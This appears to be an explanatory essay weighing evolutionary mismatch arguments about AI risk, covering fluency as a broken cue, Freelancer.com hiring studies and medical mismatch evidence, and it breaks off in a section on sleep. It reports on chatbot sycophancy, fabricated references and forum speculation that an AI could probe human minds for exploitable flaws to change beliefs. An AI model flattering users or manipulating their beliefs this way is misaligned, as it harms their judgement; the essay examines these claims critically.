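# How much weight evolutionary mismatch arguments deserve in reasoning about AI risk

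## What an evolutionary mismatch is

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that worked well in the environment where it evolved works badly in a changed one. Physicians use the idea to explain obesity and some immune disorders, and psychologists have extended it to loneliness and anxiety about status. A mismatch argument infers that people will cope badly with something because they did not evolve with it. Critics of television and social media argued this way before critics of AI applied the argument to machines that converse, persuade and keep people company. The strength of such an argument depends a good deal on what counts as a mismatch, and the technical meaning is narrower than the popular one.

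### The taste for sugar

Ripe fruit is sweet and high in calories. Where food was scarce, ancestors who liked sweet things and ate them on sight got more energy than those who were indifferent to them, and left more descendants with the same liking. The taste for sugar is therefore an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) write it as an if–then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it now, before it is gone.

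In that rule, sweetness stands in for energy, which helped the ancestors but which nobody can taste. Sweetness could do this because it accompanied energy reliably enough. A cue is a perceptible feature that a mind uses in this way, as a sign of something it cannot perceive directly. Fluent speech is also a cue when listeners take it as a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

The ancestral environment of a trait is the set of past conditions under which natural selection favoured it; much of the literature calls this the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. It is not a single place or date. For the taste for sugar, the conditions that matter are scarce food and the pairing of sweetness with nourishment, and it makes little difference what else was going on. (Researchers disagree about how much anyone can know of such conditions for other traits, especially mental ones.)

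The taste stayed the same when the food supply changed. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, describes the bodily half of the same problem. A metabolism that extracts and stores energy efficiently helps in lean times, but it adds weight when calorie-dense food is always within reach and daily life takes little effort. The delay between a change in the environment and genetic adaptation to it is called adaptive lag. According to Yong and colleagues, adaptations typically take thousands of generations to evolve, whereas agriculture is about 12,000 years old, industry about 250 and information technology about 50. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 480 generations of farming, ten of industry and two of computers.

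Human evolution has certainly lagged behind AI, but it has also lagged behind spectacles and seat belts, which nobody considers a danger to Stone Age minds.

### Why novelty is not enough

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that prevents a trait from producing its selected effect, or makes the trait worse at producing it. The selected effect is whatever the trait did that caused it to spread. The selected effect of the taste for sugar is getting energy into the body, and the pleasure is only a means to that.

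His example of a change that does not qualify as a mismatch comes from honeybees. A bee that has found nectar does a dance that sends her sisters a certain distance in a certain direction. Suppose the flowers used to grow north of the hive and now grow to the south. The dances change and the bees fly somewhere new, but they still reach nectar, which is what the dance is for. Much of modern life might be like this. When a person asks a machine for directions and gets there, an old disposition to learn from informants has worked in a setting with no ancestral precedent.

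(Cofnas himself uses "evolutionary novelty" as another name for mismatch, so in his vocabulary the relocated flowers are not novel at all. Mismatch arguments about technology usually start from novelty in the everyday sense, the sense in which the flowers' new position plainly is novel.)

Cofnas's definition also doesn't require a mismatch to be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. In a place without cats, those mechanisms can't do what they evolved to do, so there is a mismatch even though the mice are better off. Elisabeth Lloyd, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober had earlier defined mismatch to include only detrimental cases. Cofnas objects with one of their own examples, in which someone who spends most of the year indoors or under clothing burns when suddenly exposed to the sun. The burn is bad, but houses and clothes may still be good for that person overall,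 and a definition that counts only the harm makes that balance hard to discuss.

The narrower definition fits the way doctors talk, since patients seek treatment only for harmful mismatches. Cofnas's definition is more useful for assessing an argument, though, because it makes clear that someone who shows that a trait no longer does what it evolved to do must still show that people are worse off, a step that is easy to skip.

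A possible human example is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. About half of players cooperate even when the game is anonymous and played only once. According to Satoshi Kanazawa, whose explanation Cofnas reports, ancestral dealings were never anonymous and almost never guaranteed to be the last, so the mechanisms that govern exchange do not respond to either condition. If Kanazawa is right, this is a mismatch in the full sense, because the mechanism fails to maximise the player's long-run payoff, though it also makes people generous to strangers.

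### Three forms of mismatch

An evolved response takes in a cue and produces a behaviour, so it can go wrong at either step. Yong and colleagues sort these failures into three forms.

In some mismatches, a natural cue is missing or has changed in strength. Frogs in urban wetlands hear thinner choruses than frogs in natural ponds, and breed less. Similarly, the human immune system evolved alongside parasitic worms that helped to regulate it, and Manus notes that researchers now implicate the worms' disappearance in multiple sclerosis and other inflammatory conditions. A cue can also become too strong. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, whose colour, gloss and size exceed those of any female.

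In other mismatches, a new cue replaces the old one and triggers the same mechanism. Moths that steer by the moon end up trapped around street lamps. Cofnas's human examples include teddy bears, Facebook profiles and artificially sweetened food, which carry the signs of an infant, a companion and a source of calories, respectively, without being those things. Most worries about conversational AI concern this kind of mismatch, because the AI presents the cues of a knowledgeable or affectionate person when no such person is there.

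A mismatch can also occur when the cue and the response are both unchanged but the response now has worse results. Migrating thrushes fly as they always have, but now they hit the glass of an atrium. Efficient fat storage seems to be another example.

Cofnas's own scheme has four types and covers more bodily traits. It includes traits that never develop properly, as when thalidomide in the womb prevents limbs from forming. It also includes traits that develop and then fail, like the camouflage of pale moths after pollution had killed the lichen on English trees.

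Yong and colleagues warn that unpleasant feelings, such as anxiety under threat, pain after a loss and stress in competition, can be signs that adaptations are working properly. People who use the idea of mismatch often forget this. For example, a translator who lies awake because software may take her job is not necessarily mismatched to anything, since her anxiety may be serving the function it evolved for. To call her trouble a mismatch, one would have to identify an input that differs from ancestral conditions and show that this difference causes the bad outcome. Evidence for that is much harder to find than evidence that she is unhappy.

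### Supernormal stimuli

The beetle's bottle is an example of a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. The term comes from the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who built dummies that exaggerated one feature of a natural object and watched how animals responded.

Mishra describes the best-known cases in a 2025 blog post that applies the idea to chatbots. Nesting birds that usually had a clutch of three chose to sit on a clutch of five, and they left their own eggs to sit on an artificial one so large that they kept sliding off it. Gull chicks normally peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to feed them, but they preferred to peck at a larger, more vivid red spot on a stick. Male sticklebacks, small fish that drive off red-bellied rivals in the mating season, charged more aggressively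 at crude models with bright red undersides than at real rivals.

The stick did not look like a gull and the models hardly looked like fish, so the response must have depended on the red patch and little else. The response also kept growing as the feature exceeded its natural value. This is odd, but selection can explain it. A bigger egg may well give a chick a better start, so selection would have favored a preference for bigger eggs. As long as every egg in the nest came from a bird, nothing selected for an upper limit on that preference.

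Refined sugar is probably the best human candidate for a supernormal stimulus, because the response, the cue and the natural source are all known. Other human examples are less well established. Cofnas cites a 1982 study by Balling and Falk in which children who had never visited a savannah picked it from photographs of different landscapes as the best place to live or visit. He then treats the suburban lawn, which is greener and more even than any wild grass, as a supernormal savannah. The study measured the children's preference, but the claim about lawns is Cofnas's interpretation of it, and adults in the same study liked familiar landscapes about as much as the savannah.

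Mishra goes further and calls chatbots "perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created", because they offer endless patience and perfect attention and adjust to each user. This may turn out to be true, but it is an analogy, and Tinbergen's results support it less than the vivid image of a bird on a giant egg suggests. A human version of his experiment would measure a specific response to a real person and to versions of a chatbot with one feature increased by degrees, to see whether the response to the chatbot becomes stronger than the response to the person. Mishra cites no such experiment. He also accepts that people, unlike the bird, can recognise their predicament, but doubts that this is enough.

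### Early life and later life

Researchers also use "mismatch" for a change within a single lifetime. A developmental mismatch is a difference between the conditions a person grew up in and those they meet as an adult. Hoogland and Ploeger (2022) review the evidence for it in *Two Different Mismatches*. In one experiment, researchers reared female mice in stressful or enriched surroundings, then split each group between harsh and pleasant adult conditions. Mice whose adult conditions matched their early ones were more sociable and less anxious than mice whose conditions had switched in either direction. Hoogland and Ploeger judge the animal evidence strong and the human evidence mixed. One large human study found no interaction between early and recent adversity, which fits the simpler idea that stress just accumulates.

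A developmental mismatch with a new technology can disappear within a generation, as children grow up with the technology, while an evolutionary mismatch should persist even among people who grew up with it. If today's children handle chatbots much better than their grandparents do, adaptive lag will be a poor explanation of the grandparents' difficulties, since both generations have the same evolutionary past.

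Mismatch in human users is also separate from the argument that, because training AI systems is like natural selection, the systems may end up with goals their designers did not intend.

### Wilson's line about Paleolithic emotions

People arguing about technology most often express the idea by quoting the biologist Edward O. Wilson: "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology." His earliest known use of that wording was in a public conversation with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, at Harvard's Sanders Theatre on 9 September 2009 (Harvard Museum of Natural History, *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, 2009). According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, the moderator, Robert Krulwich, asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered, "Yes, if we are honest and smart," and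 then gave the sentence as his account of "the real problem of humanity".

E. O. Wilson developed his formula about human emotions, institutions and technology over some years, while discussing the destruction of nature. Wilson (2006), in *The Creation*, addressed a Southern Baptist pastor, hoping to recruit churches to defend other species. News & Review's *Save it now* quotes the book's description of humans as a "mix of Stone Age emotion, medieval self-image, and godlike technology", and ties it to cleared rainforests and warming oceans. At the New York Public Library the same month, Wilson blamed environmental damage on science and technology together with "the Paleolithic obstinacy of human beings" and an inadequate global ethic, according to the transcript of New York Public Library's *E. O. Wilson in Conversation with Ira Flatow* (2006). He returned to Sanders Theatre with the formula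 in April 2010, and Harvard Gazette's *‘Settle down,’ warns E.O. Wilson* (2010) reports that by godlike power he meant power "over the natural world". He kept using the line, and in Big Think's *What Is Human Nature?* he names banks and religions as the medieval institutions.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, took it into the technology debate. Harris had become widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. Rhyd, a newsletter writer critical of the pair's warnings about AI, notes that the Center's website displayed Wilson's sentence prominently. The quotation there begins after the "yes". By May 2023 Harris and Raskin were giving the talk recorded as Summit's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), on catastrophic risks from AI and how to upgrade institutions for a world with AI. The theme was still circulating in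 April 2026, when The Singju Post (2026) introduced a long interview with Harris by referring to "god-like powers" that outpace the human ability to govern them. The phrase is the site's own summary.

The technology that the sentence refers to has changed from chainsaws and power stations to news feeds and then to language models, but the sentence still refers to Paleolithic emotions, as if the same ones were at fault each time. In his lectures, Wilson blamed people's inability to moderate their appetite for natural resources. Someone who confides in a chatbot, or believes it too readily, is not showing that appetite. If an evolved trait is failing in these cases, it is a different trait with a different ancestral environment, and Wilson's evidence about vanishing species has no bearing on it.

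## The argument about AI, premise by premise

Wilson's sentence names no particular trait, which makes it hard to check. A mismatch argument about AI becomes checkable once someone says which trait is failing and which cue it responds to. It then needs five premises:

1. A mental mechanism uses a cue to judge something important.
2. In the ancestral environment, the cue was reliable.
3. AI produces the cue without the thing that the cue signalled.
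4. People cannot recalibrate fast enough through learning, culture or institutions.
5. The resulting errors are large and harmful.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Experimenters can test whether minds use a given cue by varying it, holding everything else constant and seeing whether people's judgements change. It is harder to establish whether the cue was reliable in the ancestral environment, because nobody can count how often fluent speakers knew their subject then, so the usual substitute is a reason why the cue would have been hard to fake. Anyone can check today whether AI separates the cue from what it signalled, for example by seeing whether a model's false answers are any less polished than its true ones.

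The premise about recalibration compares how fast people adjust with how fast AI changes, so testing it requires observations over time. Adaptive lag is not evidence for it, because people can adjust through learning, culture and institutions without genetic change. Testing the premise about harm requires comparing how people fare with AI to how they would have fared without it, counting both gains and losses.

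Only the premise about the ancestral environment mentions evolution. If someone replaced it with "until recently, the cue was reliable", the other four premises would support the conclusion just as well.

### The example of fluency

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, applies the argument in detail to conversational AI, with fluency as the clearest case. He starts from epistemic vigilance, the mental processes by which people judge whether to believe what others tell them. On the theory he adopts, from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues, listeners check a message for reasons to doubt it as they comprehend it, and provisionally accept it if they find none. A source can therefore be believed without showing any competence, as long as nothing about it arouses suspicion.

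People usually need organised knowledge to speak smoothly about a technical subject, so halting speech is a reason to doubt them. A language model composes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and the result is equally smooth whether it is true or false. Maynard calls this fluency an "honest non-signal" because the model really is fluent, but its fluency doesn't indicate knowledge the way a person's would. He thinks the same of a chatbot's helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest, though he acknowledges that the company behind it may have interests.

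People already discount many claims that take no effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. They may not discount a chatbot's claims in the same way. Maynard's explanation is that an advertiser obviously wants a sale and everyone knows that superlatives take no effort, whereas a chatbot earns no commission and its answer looks as if it took effort, especially because it addresses the user's own question.

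A made-up example shows what happens when a cue stops working. Suppose that people who know an answer speak fluently 80% of the time, and people who don't know it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is then 4. A listener who starts at even odds that the speaker knows should move to four to one, or 80%, on hearing a fluent answer. For a model that is always fluent, the ratio is 1, so the listener should ignore the fluency and go by the model's record. A listener who treats the model like a person will trust it too much if it is right 60% of the time on such questions, and too little if it is right 95% of the time.

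So AI can make a cue worthless without making people too credulous. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the AI's accuracy, which varies widely by task. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites a check in which a frontier model fabricated 44.5% of the references in research proposals it drafted without access to the literature. He also cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe.

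Kubsch, who works on science education, gives a good example of how fluency might do harm. A student asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the energy turns to heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. If the AI replies that each bounce simply uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject the answer at once. Suppose it instead says that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the way up and so dissipates kinetic energy. That is also wrong, because gravity restores that energy on the way down. The student may sense that something doesn't fit but accept the answer anyway because it sounds like physics.

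The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are generally hard to fool, and Kubsch agrees when the speaker is human. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation, which suffers over time if they are wrong. Training gives a model the same confident manner with nothing at risk, so in Kubsch's words "the machinery is intact and its cue ecology is broken". This covers both the premise that confidence was a reliable cue in the past and the premise that it fails now. Kubsch thinks readers can learn to treat uniform confidence as a warning sign, and that this learned standard can override the reflex to trust it.

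### Maynard's four mechanisms and their limits

Maynard proposes four mechanisms by which chatbots may get past epistemic vigilance. One is the separation of fluency from understanding. Another is the appearance of warmth and competence with nothing at stake. A warm person gives up time and attention, but a chatbot can be endlessly kind without giving up either, and it sounds as sure outside its knowledge as within it. People may also hand over evaluation itself, as when a user asks a chatbot whether an argument is any good. The fourth is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models become sycophantic because companies train them on people's ratings of answers, and raters like agreement. Listeners often recognize flattery by noticing the flatterer's strategy, but Maynard sees no strategy behind a chatbot's flattery.

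These do not all fit the five premises equally well. Fluency and warmth are cues, so the argument applies to them directly. Handing over evaluation to AI, however, is a habit that could weaken people's judgement even if every cue were accurate. Maynard accepts this and suggests that even perfectly accurate AI might pose a risk. He also acknowledges that getting past people's vigilance is often harmless or beneficial, as when someone who can't afford a lawyer gets reasonable legal information.

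He expects the mechanisms to weaken or stop in several situations:

- Someone has warned users that the AI may be unreliable or may be trying to mislead them.
- Users know that a decision matters and deliberate over it.
- They repeatedly see the AI make mistakes.
- They know the subject well.
- They are comparing the AI's answer with other sources.

The remaining cases are mostly casual questions about unfamiliar subjects, where the AI is the only source. Plenty of chatbot use is like that, but it is a much narrower category than human judgement in general.

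Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more at risk than others, because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice its errors. This is slightly at odds with his expectation that expertise protects people. Both claims can be true if a programmer can catch every invented function name and still let the AI frame the problem.

He acknowledges that "direct tests of the Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis remain to be conducted". The findings he gathers on fluency and sycophancy are consistent with the hypothesis, but nobody designed those studies to test it. He suggests tests such as adding hedges and hesitations to a model's answers to see whether readers believe them less, and comparing AI text with equally fluent human text.

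Maynard also leaves the premise about recalibration open. He points out that vigilance is partly learned, and that people learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. But he also suggests that the effect of fluency may lie partly beyond conscious control. He cites a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg for the claim that the effect persists despite explicit warnings, though according to the study's title, warnings reduce it.

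### A cue that stopped working

Economists have documented a case that fits nearly the whole argument on Freelancer.com, an online market where workers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers hiring for coding jobs used to treat a proposal tailored to the job as a sign of a good worker. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. The cue was reliable because tailoring took effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job, but it stopped predicting this after language models spread.

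The employers had learned, not evolved, to use this cue in job applications, and AI still made it unreliable. That is some reason to think the ancestral environment matters less to the argument than its usual wording suggests.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier period and removed all written signals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total benefit to both sides of the market fell by only 1%.

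Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that wrote their cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, starting within a month, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but they call this result preliminary and note that relying on reputation may hurt newcomers.

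In this market, AI clearly made a cue unreliable, but the premises about slow recalibration and large harm look mostly false. However, the employers had advantages that a lonely person confiding in a chatbot lacks. Many hired repeatedly, they could see whether the work got done, and they had another indicator to use.

### Effects sorted by motive

Fluency and tailoring are both cues to competence, but AI may affect minds in many other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) offer a general framework for sorting these effects. They start from the common view in evolutionary psychology that people have several distinct motives, each of which evolved to deal with a particular problem and responds to particular cues. A dark alley, for instance, activates the self-protection motive. They then ask which cues AI supplies to each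 motive.

The self-protection motive responds to strangers. An AI that talks like a person without being one may register as a member of an out-group, so Lim and colleagues expect people to be suspicious of it, and they cite economic games in which people gave machines less than they gave humans. The mating motives respond to signs that desirable partners are available. Ancestral people met perhaps a few dozen potential mates in a lifetime, whereas someone on a dating app can see hundreds of attractive faces in a short time, some of which AI has generated or improved. Lim and colleagues expect this to make people slower to commit and less satisfied with their partners. Fraudsters can also exploit the mating motives, and already use deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or video) to pose as someone attractive in live video calls.

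AI affects status mainly through work. It can replace people, and it lets novices do what once took long experience, as navigation software let new drivers find routes that taxi drivers had learned by heart. The motive to affiliate makes people receptive to messages that suit their group, which AI can mass-produce, and to fraudulent emails that seem to come from their employer.

Lim and colleagues classify mismatches much as Yong and colleagues do, but they also look for matches, features of AI that help people pursue their evolved goals. One study they cite found that people in relationships desired their partners more after a flirtatious encounter with a virtual character. Lim and colleagues also suggest that younger and more intelligent people may suffer less from the mismatches.

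The framework is useful for producing hypotheses, since every entry names a motive and a cue. It does less to show that people can't recalibrate or are worse off overall, and Lim and colleagues leave much of that to future research. They note, for example, that AI-generated misinformation does not so far appear more deceptive than human misinformation. Some entries may not be mismatches. A worker who worries about a machine that really can do her job seems to be reading the cue correctly, like the translator who lies awake. The framework also allows opposite predictions about trust, because a humanlike machine can count as a stranger or as a friend.

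### Minds with exploitable flaws

Some writers on internet forums about AI safety make a much stronger claim, which doesn't depend on any particular cue. They argue that natural selection builds minds piecemeal, to work well enough in one environment. Any mind built this way, including an alien's, should therefore have flaws that nobody has found because nobody has searched hard enough. They think an AI with detailed records of how millions of people behave could find these flaws by trying one approach after another and keeping whatever worked, until it could change what a given person believes or wants. They compare this to a zero-day exploit, an attack on software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about.

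In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai draws a related conclusion from machine learning. Learned systems tend to fail on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them) and under distributional shift (when inputs differ from the training data). Dai sees no reason to expect that human values are free of similar problems. He worries that even an AI trying to do what people want could accidentally trigger these problems, perhaps by giving people power faster than their moral development can keep up. This is in effect a mismatch argument in which the human past corresponds to the training data. One reply on the forums is that deliberate human reasoning has worked rather well in settings far from the ancestral environment.

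Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* (2026) gives a magazine version of the idea. It starts with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that commentators took for a mistake, and with the software flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found, many in code that had been in use for ten to twenty years. It then suggests that a great deal about persuasion may also remain undiscovered, since the website Upworthy needed mass testing in 2013 to work out the headline formulas now known as clickbait.

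That might be so, but an attacker can run a program a million times, reset it after each attempt and see at once whether the attack worked. This weakens the analogy, because people remember earlier attempts, talk to their friends and sometimes leave.

Critics on the forums also object that people are far more robust than software. A good exploit can give an attacker complete control of a computer, whereas junk food exploits the taste for sugar about as well as anything does and only makes people eat somewhat more. Defenders answer that religions and political movements have got people to act against their own interests without exploiting any hidden flaw, and that influence well short of total control can still be disastrous. This is a fair point, but it shifts the argument from hidden flaws to familiar kinds of influence, which historians and experimenters can study.

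A more moderate view, found on the forums since the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, is that persuasion tools will probably improve gradually and defences will improve too, so people's collective ability to reason will get worse but not collapse. The reasons given are that language models are advancing quickly, companies can measure more of what people think, and persuaders get feedback faster than past propagandists did. Small effects would still matter on this view, because a society that reasons slightly worse will handle other dangers, including AI, slightly worse. The view barely relies on evolution, and persuasion experiments can count for or against it because it predicts modest effects in the near future.

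### Three conclusions of different strength

People who argue along these lines draw at least three conclusions, often without separating them:

- **Unreliable cues:** some signs that people use to judge others no longer work when AI produces them.
- **Net harm:** people are worse off on balance as a result.
- **Failed judgement:** people can no longer tell what to believe or whom to trust.

The conclusion that cues are unreliable requires only the first three premises, while the conclusion that AI does net harm requires all five. The conclusion that people's judgement fails requires the further premise that AI defeats most cues at once, along with the checks people use when a cue fails, such as asking someone else or comparing a claim with what they already know.

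In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 81 people judge polished summaries, some accurate and some fabricated. With nothing else to go on, participants gave the fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference well within chance. When a display indicated how much evidence supported each text, they rated the accurate ones 4.15 points higher. The researchers had set the display to the right answer in advance, and their automatic version was barely better than chance at spotting false answers. Fluency didn't help participants identify the accurate summaries, but the same people judged well when they had a better cue.

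Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, found that readers may not even need the display. Each of 99 students read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, which GPT-4 had written in a matching style. On a seven-point credibility scale, the accurate dialogue averaged 5.30, a moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73, and one claiming that muscles' electromagnetic fields realign neural pathways 3.36. Only 62% of the students recognised that an AI was involved, so many must have been reacting to the content. The false claims were fairly outlandish, and students would probably have found subtler ones more credible. They were also about as willing to share the pseudoscience as the accurate advice, so noticing that something is dubious may not stop people from sharing it.

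Writers nevertheless readily infer failed judgement from unreliable cues. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins with the fact that models produce convincing text without testing it as people test beliefs. It ends with "Epistemia", a structural condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation and the user becomes passive. But a fact about models doesn't show that users stop evaluating, and the students' ratings are at least partial evidence that they don't.

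*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025), a paper on AI governance, makes the same argument in a few lines. It says that AI works at speeds "far beyond the conditions for which the human mind evolved" and concludes that the result is weakened vigilance, cognitive overload, emotional fatigue and social apathy. Its example is people's indifference to protecting their personal data, but long consent forms and a sense that refusing is pointless could explain that indifference just as well. *Stone Age Minds in the Age of AI*, a journal's call for papers with a deadline in February 2026, is more cautious and lists as a question whether AI can exploit evolved biases in attention, trust or decision-making.

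People easily move from one of these three conclusions to the next because a single anecdote seems to fit them all. Someone who believes a fluent falsehood has relied on a bad cue and may well have been harmed, but one such case doesn't show that human judgement in general has failed. Evidence of that would have to show people going wrong on many subjects even when they had reason to doubt, another source to hand and time to consult it.

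## What evidence a mismatch claim needs

Researchers have tested mismatch claims about disease more thoroughly than claims about the mind, partly because a heart attack is easier to count than a lapse of judgement. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three criteria for such a claim, which they take from earlier work by Michael Gurven and Daniel Lieberman:

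1. The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one.
2. A specific feature of the environment, which differs between the two, accounts for the difference.
3. A known mechanism leads from that feature to the condition.

Nobody can examine people in the ancestral environment, so researchers compare industrial populations with people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Lea and colleagues consider this the best proxy available, but they warn that these people are not ancestral, since their ways of life have changed too. Like people in the past, they do hard physical work, eat little or no processed food and get hardly any medical treatment. The lack of treatment makes the comparison harder, as do poor sanitation and a different mix of ages, because all three cause differences in disease that have nothing to do with mismatch.

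### Heart disease

Heart disease meets the criteria better than almost any other condition. People in subsistence societies rarely get it. Their average cholesterol is much lower than that of American adults, and neither their cholesterol nor their blood pressure rises much with age. Researchers have also found effects within single societies as their members adopt a more industrialised way of life. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between continents, since the people being compared share their ancestry and much of their culture.

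Physical activity is the environmental feature with the best evidence. Adults in subsistence societies get 5 to 10 times as much each day as adults in industrial ones. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who hunt and garden in Bolivia, both average more than 900 minutes a week of moderate to vigorous activity. But they also eat differently from people in industrial societies and live in different kinds of communities, so the comparison alone can't isolate the effect of physical activity.

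For that reason Lea and colleagues also look inside industrial populations. They cite an analysis of 661,137 adults in the United States and Europe that compared weekly minutes of leisure exercise with the risk of death, adjusted for age. It found a dose-response relationship, in which the outcome changes along with the amount of exposure. They also report that people in industrial countries who are as active as foragers have similarly low rates of heart disease. (These are still correlations, and people who are already ill exercise less, so part of the relationship may run the other way.)

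The mechanism is known too, at least in outline. Vigorous activity increases nitric oxide production, makes the arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation, all of which protect the heart.

The remaining claim, that too little vigorous movement harms the arteries in particular ways, is much narrower than "modern life is bad for the heart". Lea and colleagues add that diet and social conditions surely matter as well.

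### APOL1 and the shortage of genetic cases

A stricter version of the third criterion requires a gene variant that natural selection favoured and that is harmless or helpful in the old environment but harmful in the new one. Lea and colleagues expected such variants to be easy to find, but report "only a handful of clear cases".

One of the clearest examples, described in *Lessons From APOL1 Animal Models*, involves the gene APOL1 and trypanosomes, the parasites that cause African sleeping sickness. The gene makes a protein that circulates in the blood on cholesterol-carrying particles. When a trypanosome takes in one of these particles, the protein forms channels inside the parasite and kills it. Some trypanosomes then evolved a protein that binds to the human one and stops it from working. Two variants of APOL1, G1 and G2, interfere with this binding, so people who carry them can kill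 these parasites again, but the variants also raise the risk of kidney disease.

One copy of an APOL1 risk variant is enough to improve protection against the resistant parasites, but two copies substantially raise the risk of kidney disease, according to *Recessive, gain-of-function toxicity in an APOL1 BAC transgenic mouse model*. *The APOL1 p.N264K variant is co-inherited with the G2 kidney disease risk* reports a 7- to 30-fold increase for certain kidney diseases. About 13–15% of African Americans have two copies, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease*. They live where nobody catches sleeping sickness, so the variants raise their risk of kidney disease without benefiting them.

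The evidence for this case is nearly complete, and includes the parasite that drove the selection and the molecule that killed it. The variants arose within the past 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, so the relevant ancestral environment is fairly recent, confined to parts of Africa, and has little to do with the Stone Age. Evolution can evidently work faster than talk of adaptive lag suggests, but not fast enough to adapt people to a technology that is a few years old.

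Another of the clear cases involves a variant of a gene called CREBRF, which many Samoans carry. The variant shows signs of past selection and, in cultured cells, reduces energy use and increases fat storage. It raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold, which fits the idea that Samoans' ancestors needed to store fat for times when food was scarce. But it also lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes 1.6-fold, which Lea and colleagues find puzzling. So even when the gene behind a mismatch is known, it can be unclear whether carriers are worse off.

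The shortage of such cases doesn't refute the other mismatch claims in medicine, because most traits depend on many genes with small effects, which are hard to detect. But Lea and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear how widely the framework applies to complex traits.

### An experiment with ultra-processed food

Researchers studying food can assign people to an environment instead of comparing people who already live in different ones. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made from many ingredients. Some researchers have suggested that people overeat them because they are unnaturally appealing, much as the giant egg was to Tinbergen's birds.

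In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues published a trial in which 20 adults lived for 28 days on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. As *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* describes, the researchers matched the two diets for calories offered, energy density, protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, fibre and sodium. Participants rated the diets as equally pleasant and familiar, and they could eat as much as they liked.

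Participants ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that they gained 0.9 kg during two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg during two weeks on the unprocessed one. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, not protein.

So something about the ultra-processed diet made people overeat, and in a controlled setting. The trial didn't support the explanation in terms of a supernormal stimulus, though. If the food had been unnaturally appealing, people should have rated it as more pleasant, and they didn't. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* considers two other explanations, the speed at which people eat such food and the number of calories in each mouthful. (Hall's team had counted drinks when they matched the diets for energy density, so the solid food could still differ.)

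A defender of the supernormal explanation could reply that Tinbergen measured how gull chicks behaved toward the stick, not how much they liked it, and that by this standard eating 500 extra calories a day is the stronger response. This seems fair, but it doesn't show which feature of the food people are responding to. To find out, researchers would have to increase one feature at a time, and Hall's team designed their trial to compare whole diets.

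In a later trial in England, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), 55 overweight or obese adults each followed two eight-week diets, one minimally processed and one ultra-processed. Both diets met official advice on healthy eating, and the participants already got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the other. Processing made a difference in the same direction as before, but they still lost weight on an ultra-processed diet once it met the guidelines. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) reports that the trials so far have involved only about 10 to 55 people each and lasted eight weeks at most.

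### How long foragers sleep

Some mismatch claims sound as plausible as the one about heart disease but are wrong. One is that electric light, and later television and the internet, cut human sleep well below its natural length. People were already complaining about lost sleep in the 1880s.

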